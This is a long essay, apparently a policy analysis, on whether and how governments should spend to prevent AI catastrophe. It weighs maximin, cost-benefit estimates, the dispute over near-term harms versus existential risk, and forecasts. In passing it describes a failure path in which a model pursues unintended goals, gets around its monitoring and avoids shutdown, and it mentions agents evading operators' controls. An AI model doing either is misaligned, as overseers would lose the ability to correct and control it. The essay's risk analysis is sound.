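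A serious AI danger could meet most of these conditions, but the one about gains is hard to meet. People would lose little if a company spent a few extra weeks testing a model for dangerous abilities, but they might lose a great deal under a permanent ban on advanced AI, including cures for common diseases. A ban also has its own worst case, such as a natural pandemic that AI-assisted medicine could have stopped. Maximin is therefore a much stronger argument for safeguards that preserve most of the benefits than for a ban.

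Sunstein set similar limits. In *Maximin*, a 2020 article, he called the rule generally a bad idea for regulation but named four conditions that could make it attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour eliminating the worst outcome, because it is fairly likely or because it is so bad that even a very small probability is enough. The other two are unknown probabilities and fat tails, where he worried about precautions that cost too much or eliminate the chance of a "miracle", an extraordinarily large benefit that may be as hard to predict as the catastrophe.

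Officials can sometimes avoid the problem by checking whether the benefits exceed the costs across the whole plausible range. In the 2024 article, Sunstein imagines a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of $150 million to $5 billion, which makes it worth adopting whatever the odds. This works less well for AI as a whole, because the possible harms run from nothing to extinction and the possible benefits are also huge. Sunstein offers no general solution and describes the end of his article as a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists.

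### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, so a government that wanted to prevent one would have to learn from near misses, tests and smaller accidents, and get its precautions right the first time.

*Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes two meanings of "irreversible." The first concerns lost flexibility. It may be worth giving something up to keep a choice open until more is known, and in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) Sunstein compared this to buying an option. For example, an AI company could first offer a new model only through its own servers, because it could later withdraw access if the model proved dangerous but couldn't recall downloaded copies. The second meaning concerns the loss of something unique that has no substitute, and extinction is irreversible in both senses.

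The option value of waiting also rests on flexibility, so irreversibility can count against restrictions that are hard to lift. Weitzman saw this conflict in climate policy, where greenhouse gases accumulate for centuries but massive spending on clean technology might turn out to be partly unnecessary. The choice depends on how bad each mistake would be and how hard it would be to undo. A country that overspent on AI safety for ten years could stop and would still have its other resources.

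This comparison is harder if delaying AI would also lead to deaths. In a set of slides, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considered whether to develop an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but had a one-time chance of killing everyone. People who valued each doubling of income equally would accept a 33% risk, while people who cared much less about extra income once they were rich would accept 2% or less. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even quite cautious people would accept about 25%. People who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to fear death from AI more than death from cancer.

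Extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths only if something besides the deaths matters, such as children not yet born or the survival of a civilisation. Estimates of acceptable risk vary widely between economic models. In the baseline case of Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a benevolent planner would develop AI that raised growth to 30% a year only if the immediate risk of extinction was below 0.28%.

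### The case without future generations

Longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future, argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that this argument would justify cutting pensions and medical care for minuscule reductions in extinction risk, and that no democratic government could do this and keep its voters' support. They reach a more moderate conclusion using the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to major regulations.

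They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

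Shulman and Thornley then propose a package that includes vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and assume that it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would pay for itself even without counting the benefit to future generations. With less cautious assumptions, including a cut of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits would be over 20 times the cost.

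Whether the package is worth funding depends mainly on how much it would cut the risk. Shulman and Thornley find it plausible that, across a large set of worlds like ours, it would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand, a cut of 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the cut would need to be at least about 0.06 percentage points for the benefits to cover the costs.

Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley calculate that this spending is justified by its effect on pandemics about as damaging as COVID-19, which have happened about once a century. Up to $10 billion would go to AI research and governance, but no comparable historical record supports that spending.

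*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers only AI and starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If policymakers value a life at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones concluded, in both a March 2025 draft and the published chapter, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considered, even without counting the benefit to future generations.

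In the draft's model, people divide their income each year between consumption and safety, and face a single risk of extinction at the end of the period. The baseline risk is 1% after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable part that remains. Jones found that they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Because nobody knows the right inputs, he also ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

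Jones's own figures don't support the baseline result. A year's GDP is about $85,000 a person. Spending all of it would cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 a person at $10 million a life. Jones seems to have mixed his units by comparing a life valued at 180 times one year's consumption with income over a ten-year period. The simulations have the same problem.

The simpler argument about $100,000 a person still holds, but that figure is the value of removing the whole risk. Growiec and Prettner also assume that the risk can be removed completely. They find that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to do so, even at a low estimate of the danger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that work like Jones's takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

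Spending 1% of GDP for one year would cost about $850 a person and be worthwhile if it cut the risk by 0.0085 percentage points. That reduction is about two and a half times the effect Jones assumes for the first 1%. Early spending may well be this effective, since Shulman and Thornley estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on preventing AI catastrophe, and the first projects are likely to be the best. To be worthwhile, a $1 billion programme would have to cut the chance of every American's death by only about 1 in 3.4 million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so officials would have to judge the programme by whether its tests and safeguards worked.

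## The case for dealing with near-term harms first, and whether the two compete

A $1 billion programme against AI catastrophe would use money, experts and political attention that could otherwise help people AI already harms. This objection became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harms AI systems were already causing. The four were known for a 2021 paper, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of ever larger language models.

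### Known victims and known remedies

Gebru and colleagues point to particular groups of people, including immigrants who face "digital border walls", workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems, and artists whose work companies took for profit. A regulator can ask these people what happened to them and, later, whether a remedy worked, which it cannot do for a catastrophe that has not happened.

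Some of these victims also have a claim of justice, which a comparison of expected losses leaves out. A company that took an artist's work owes that artist something, even if the same money could save more lives elsewhere. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the rights-first position of AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group. On this view, benefits to other people cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

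Near-term harms also have fairly clear remedies. Gebru and colleagues want laws that make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products generate. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare AI-powered manipulation to phishing, which people already fight with training and software. They write that trying to predict how a superintelligence would manipulate people might be interesting but gives regulators no concrete steps to take.

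Richards and colleagues also argue that attention is limited. Governments pass only so many laws each year, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about, so one frightening topic can crowd out the rest. Richards and colleagues claim that prioritizing existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that prioritizing known harms does not impair work on existential risk. The second claim is doubtful, because an official who spends the year on AI hiring tools cannot spend it testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. The claim would hold only if fixing today's problems also removed most of the danger of catastrophe, which Richards and colleagues think it may.

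Talk of extinction may also suit the companies that build AI. It advertises how powerful their products are, and Gebru and colleagues object that describing AI as a mind shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. Loi and colleagues add that a superintelligence doesn't threaten profits the way rules on present harms do, because the companies do well if it stays under control and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. Companies have resisted criticism of present harms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) recounts how Google ousted Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, after she co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

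But the opposite argument, that catastrophe is not urgent, can also benefit companies that want to release more capable models quickly. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was among those who said that current problems deserved full attention and that predictions about future AI were speculative. A Google vice president co-wrote the *Noema* essay. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) made a similar argument. Meta is a donor to Brookings, a Washington think tank, which says that donations do not influence its authors' findings.

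### Denying the danger or ranking it lower

Some of these critics don't believe in the catastrophe at all. Gebru and colleagues call powerful digital minds "imaginary". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that claims of existential risk lack empirical support and distract from surveillance, concentrated power and an AI investment bubble. If this is right, money spent on preventing an AI takeover is wasted even if no one needs it elsewhere.

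In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price responds to a *Nature* editorial that contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about extinction with serious discussion of actual risks. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it, so anyone who dismisses that danger has to be very sure. Confident estimates can be badly wrong. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the space shuttle, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the Challenger disaster put the risk at about 1 in 100.

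Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that could wipe out humanity. Hardly anyone could be certain that an unprecedented technology is that safe. The standard therefore rules out confidently dismissing the risk, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on prevention.

Other critics accept that a catastrophe is possible but rank it lower. Richards and colleagues write that extinction through a superintelligent AI "is not an impossibility", and they support some research on it. They object to making the risk a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, partly because they expect plenty of warning. To do without people, an AI system would first need an economy that could mine metals, make chips and run power plants without them, and people could intervene at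 each step towards it. Richards and colleagues think the best way to prepare for a system that tries to manipulate people into helping it is to address the manipulation that AI makes possible today.

Brookings made the most direct case for this ranking in July 2025. It wanted policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms, because resources were shrinking and general intelligence seemed remote. It said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. That is no longer true, as AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. Brookings also said that protective measures would become necessary as AI moved towards general intelligence, so its own reasoning now supports ranking catastrophic risks higher than Brookings did then.

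Loi and colleagues also take long-term risks seriously, and their objection would hold even if progress were faster. They reject the longtermist practice of multiplying a guessed probability by the interests of almost endless future generations, because the product will outweigh any present harm. They write that the two perspectives will stay at odds as long as people reason this way, since one framework is "designed to override the other". This is a fair criticism of longtermism, but it doesn't apply to every case for prevention. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit calculation, for example, counts only Americans and gives a finite sum that other programmes can compete with, although it still doesn't account for rights.

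### The distraction argument

Whether the two agendas compete is partly a factual matter, and for years people mostly asserted an answer in newspapers and interviews. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the critics' reasoning as a formal argument:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
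2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 needs evidence that the discussion caused the four effects. Premise 2 needs evidence even more, because all four effects could occur even as work on present harms grew.

Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms, until alarm about extinction leads it to spend 50 hours on that risk. If the total stays at 100, present harms get only 50 hours. Critics who complain of distraction have this case in mind. If the alarm also raises the total to 160, present harms get 110 hours, which is more than before even though their share has fallen to 69%. People who reply that the world can worry about more than one thing are thinking of this case.

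Swoboda and colleagues found little support for premise 1. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings about extinction do. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but executives in other industries have long been prominent too, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. AI companies also haven't consistently steered discussion towards the future. When Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate images in 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. As for politicians, Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

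On premise 2, they argue that attention is not always zero-sum and that concern about extinction can strengthen the case for regulating AI now, though they concede that it could still cause some distraction. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper's examples show that politicians kept working on present harms, but not how much more they might have done without the talk of extinction.

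Swoboda and colleagues take their evidence on attention and money from a late-2023 analysis that compared the months before and after interest in existential risk surged that spring. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose. In a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI, searches about existential risk were associated with slightly more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group against biased AI, and slightly less interest in copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Funding for groups that work on present harms also held up. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a three-year grant of $1.33 million, after a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021.

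The analysis had weaknesses, which its author acknowledged. The statistical model assumed that no hidden factor drove both kinds of search, but one probably did. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of the 2023 funding before the surge, and any loss of funding might have appeared only later. The analysis is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms, but it could easily have missed a slow decline.

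### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group saw five news headlines about existential risks, with short opening texts. Other groups saw headlines about immediate risks or AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

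In the first study, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The third study measured all three.

As expected, people who read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third. The 0.12 difference could easily be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi's correction for the number of hypotheses they tested.

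One result favoured the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). In the larger third study, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Participants in that study considered AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

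The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job loss. However, they measured responses to a single set of headlines, not to years of news coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers highly without choosing between them, as a senator must when deciding which one to spend an hour on.

### Hearings, policy documents and research money

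Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, as the distraction argument would predict. But this pattern is older than the alarm about extinction. Leach cites an earlier study of more than fifteen hearings before another Senate committee between 2015 and 2020, which found that industry executives promoted their preferred view of privacy at every hearing. Two of the six AI hearings also focused on present harms, one on journalism and the other on election deepfakes.

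*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader count, based on 684 federal laws, proposals and other documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Security, the reliability of AI systems and failures of governance came up more often than most social and economic risks. Environmental harm and the devaluation of human effort rarely appeared. Finance and healthcare also got relatively little coverage, although experts considered them highly vulnerable.

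This suggests that federal policymakers neglect some present harms, but not that concern about extinction displaced them. Security and reliability matter to both camps, and one of the most neglected topics was a fairly new concern, the danger from AI agents interacting with one another. The count has limits. A language model classified the documents, after a trial in which researchers compared several models with human reviewers on six documents. General laws against discrimination or fraud may also cover harms that AI-specific documents leave out.

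In the American states, enthusiasm for AI may be drawing more attention away from present harms than fear of catastrophe is. *Regulating AI* (2026) reports that state committees worried mainly about privacy, misuse of data, overreliance on AI and job loss, but discussed benefits more than harms. For government services, 83% mentioned benefits and 58% mentioned harms. For agriculture, none mentioned any risks.

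The critics have a stronger point about research money. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on preventing misalignment. That is over 250 times the Ford Foundation's 2023 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League. Funders concerned about existential risk have also paid for staff in politics. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

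These figures show an imbalance, but money for one cause doesn't necessarily come from the other. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and might otherwise have spent the $336 million on global health. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise notes that doubts about existential risk from AI could make work on poverty, health or climate change more attractive. Competition is easier to establish inside a single institution with a fixed budget, but none of these studies measured how agency staff divide their time.

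### Working on both

Many dangers belong on both the near-term and the catastrophic-risk agendas. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated present and future dangers on one scale of severity. They put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from people acting on false information at 12.8%, even though this sounds like a typical near-term issue.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) explains how present harms might add up to a catastrophe. In her "decisive" scenario, one superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In her "accumulative" scenario, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived. Her example of the accumulative scenario is set in 2040, after deepfakes have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of jobs. An AI-driven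 cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe official information, and governments struggling at home cannot cooperate or prevent regional wars from spreading.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She sees this as a reason to build better monitoring, though she acknowledges that such monitoring would need a lot of development.

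Her scenario shows how such a collapse could happen, but not how likely it is. It only partly unites the agendas, because she accepts that some social harms have no existential implications. If a biased program wrongly refuses someone a loan, the refusal probably doesn't contribute to the collapse of civilisation, but the person still deserves a remedy.

Slow damage is worth watching for because assessors may overlook it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes "trajectory neglect", in which assessors concentrate on vivid disasters or single bad answers and so underestimate harms that build up through long use. A chatbot might pass every test of its individual replies and still make a user more isolated over a year. Some studies have found that AI companions briefly reduce loneliness, so researchers would have to specify the harm and follow users over time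 to find out whether this happens.

People can also support the same policy for different reasons. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which groups set aside a disagreement they are unlikely to resolve soon and agree on a practical measure they all want urgently. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights worked this way. In AI policy, Stix and Maas see room for such agreements on norms for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and protecting people from manipulation and surveillance. Someone worried about privacy might support limits on surveillance because of what companies do with personal data today, while a longtermist might support them because a future regime could use surveillance to impose its values forever.

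Stix and Maas warn that these agreements can break down when circumstances change, and that a quick compromise can cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. The agreement can also be too vague to matter. Everyone can support "responsible AI development", but a certification scheme with named safety tests would commit them to specific requirements.

Some measures would help with both near-term harms and catastrophic risks, though to different degrees. An incident reporting system could collect cases of wrongful arrest and cases in which an AI agent evaded its operators' controls, but it would help less with a catastrophe that had no smaller precursors. Independent audits could test the same model for bias and for dangerous abilities, although the auditors would need different skills for each.

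Legal liability works best against harms a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. Liability would give it a strong reason to prevent fraud and a much weaker one to prevent a catastrophe.

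### Where the aims still conflict

The sharpest conflict is over openness. Restricting the release of open-weight models makes sense to people who fear that a dangerous system could spread and be impossible to recall. Richards and colleagues point out that the same restriction could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose their model designs and training data. This would help outsiders find bias, but it could also help a rival or hostile state build a dangerous system.

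Centralised control raises a similar problem. Kasirzadeh recommends international monitoring of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, for the decisive scenario and a network of specialised regulators for the accumulative one. She thinks governments can combine the two approaches. But strict controls could concentrate power, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned, and Gebru and colleagues count concentrated power among the harms AI is already causing.

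Technical work can conflict as well. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may be a priority for someone concerned with discrimination but useless against a system that pursues the wrong goals.

Institutions can reduce these conflicts by matching their response to the danger. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts risks by urgency and potential severity, and assigns them to rapid response, safeguards before release, long-term monitoring or routine management. Urgency depends on how often harm is already occurring, how fast it can spread and how long people have to intervene. This gives a regulator a reason to act on a wave of fraud immediately and to test models for dangerous abilities before release. But the scheme sets no numerical thresholds, so a regulator with money for only one more team would still have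 to judge how likely a catastrophe is.

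## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated well enough to guide policy

A regulator can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by counting similar past events, modeling the ways a system could fail, or asking people who know the subject. Counting works tolerably for pandemics, and engineers model failures in nuclear reactors. Nearly every published figure for AI comes from asking people.

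### Counting past events

Three influenza pandemics struck in the twentieth century, a base rate of about 3% a year, which matches a British government estimate. Three is a small sample, and a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 9% a year could easily have produced that many. But epidemiologists at least agree on what a pandemic is, have records of several, and have reason to think new ones will start in much the same way.

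The track record of AI is too short to give a useful estimate of the annual chance of catastrophe. About four years have passed since ChatGPT came out. Assuming a constant annual chance, four years without a catastrophe would rule out only chances above 53% a year at the usual 95% confidence level. Future systems will also be more capable than those released so far, so even that limit may not apply to them.

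Analysts can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from the longer record of some other kind of event, which statisticians call a reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) list some of the classes that have been tried, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They object that none of these helps anyone judge whether developers will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

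Nobody has recorded an AI catastrophe, and although there have been many small AI accidents, no known law connects their number to the number of large ones. Astronomers can estimate how often to expect a civilisation-ending asteroid strike, which nobody has recorded either, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises. Data from nuclear tests also help them work out how much dust would ruin the world's harvests.

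### Multiplying along a failure path

Nuclear engineers cannot wait for enough meltdowns to count. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by multiplying the failure rates along each path that leads to it and then adding up the paths. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, there is a one-in-ten chance that the operators won't restore power before the core overheats. The chance of a meltdown by this path is

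0.1 × (1/50 × 1/50) × 0.1 = 0.000004 a year,

or 1 in 250,000. The calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. If there were a 1-in-200 chance that whatever cut the power, such as a tsunami, also disabled both generators, the risk would be about 1 in 20,000.

An equivalent path for AI might begin with a company training a model that pursues goals nobody intended. The company's tests then miss the problem, the model gets around its monitoring, and people fail to shut it down. Researchers can test a model thousands of times and count the failures, as engineers can with a generator, but the model may behave differently once it is in use, and nobody has observed the last steps on the path. The steps probably aren't independent, because a system able to defeat one safeguard is more likely to defeat the next. There are also many other paths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)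 points out that a single "rogue AI" cannot represent all the ways in which misuse, competition, failures inside organisations and interactions between AI systems could combine.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates multiplied the probabilities of the steps leading to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI and arrived at a best estimate of about 1.6%. Bates argued that averages mislead when each step's probability is very uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with no way to tell which. The average chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But the chance is below 1% in half of the possible cases, and it reaches 73% only when all three steps are likely. The danger in this example is therefore probably small, but a government that doesn't know which case it is in should still use 12.5% to calculate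 expected loss, because the case where all three steps are likely contributes most of the expected deaths.

An assessment can include only the paths to catastrophe that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the main obstacle for AI. When regulators review a new drug, they may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and what it costs. Doctors took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, laboratory tests and reporting systems for counting such harms. Advanced AI could cause disasters that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues add that people tend to infer future dangers only from dangers they have already seen.

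### The argument that no estimate is good enough

Experts can always name a probability, even without a record of past events or a model. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They accept that a forecaster who cannot explain an estimate might still earn trust through past accuracy, as good election forecasters do. But they argue that this doesn't work for extinction, because accuracy on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of accuracy on very rare events.

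Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these errors hardly affect the second forecaster's overall score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to identify the better forecaster under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

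The result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events that were really one-in-a-million, they would expect about five to happen, and they would soon see their error when none did. Nobody has 500 questions that resemble AI extinction, so the objection still holds for that risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might estimate too low, because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's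 freedom has the burden of proof. That standard is reasonable for judging a ban on open models but doesn't suit decisions such as how many inspectors to hire.

The usual reply to doubts about such estimates is that policy decisions imply a probability anyway. Suppose a $1 billion measure would halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The measure would pay for itself if that chance were above 0.02%. A government that rejects it is acting as if the chance were lower or the measure wouldn't work, even if no official wrote down a number. Writing the estimate down at least lets others challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that published forecasts make people accountable for their predictions about AI and can complement scenario planning.

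Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid the need for an estimate by recommending policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that such policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. The reader also asked how they could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against risk estimates is a strong objection to treating a survey's 5% as a measurement, but a weaker one to asking whether a policy would be worthwhile at risks of 0.1%, 5% and 20%.

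A low estimate of the probability of catastrophe may already assume that people will act to prevent it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth and expected to deflect it, they could truthfully forecast a low chance of impact, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same problem when they assume that governments will respond to warnings.

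### What researchers and forecasters have estimated

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences included several versions of a question about extinction. In one version, respondents estimated the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was much higher because some people gave very high answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

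Small changes in a question can greatly affect the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for the "full automation of labor" differed by more than 69 years from their date for machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. Answers also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard on AI existential risk, organisers asked the audience a version of the extinction question, and the average answer was 50.5%.

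The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to try to get better estimates than a survey would. The 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting politics and world events. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for them to discuss the risks in teams, with cash prizes, until the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill produced a consensus.

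AI experts and superforecasters who took part in a forecasting exercise did not agree on the risk from AI. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter of them at 0.25% or below and a quarter at 12% or above. The organisers found that few participants had changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Experts and superforecasters were proportionally closer on the risk from all causes combined. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters for a global catastrophe by 2100, and 6% and 1% for extinction.

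In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They looked together for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Much of the disagreement came from broader differences in worldview, which new facts about AI would not necessarily settle.

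These figures are out of date, since the tournament ended before ChatGPT existed and the survey and the follow-up date from 2023. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered new questions, including one about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' answers without a scenario, along with similar forecasts by four leading AI models.

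| Chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the rapid scenario, the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. The experts disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Some gave low figures because they expected governments to act, so those figures are not a reason for governments to do nothing.

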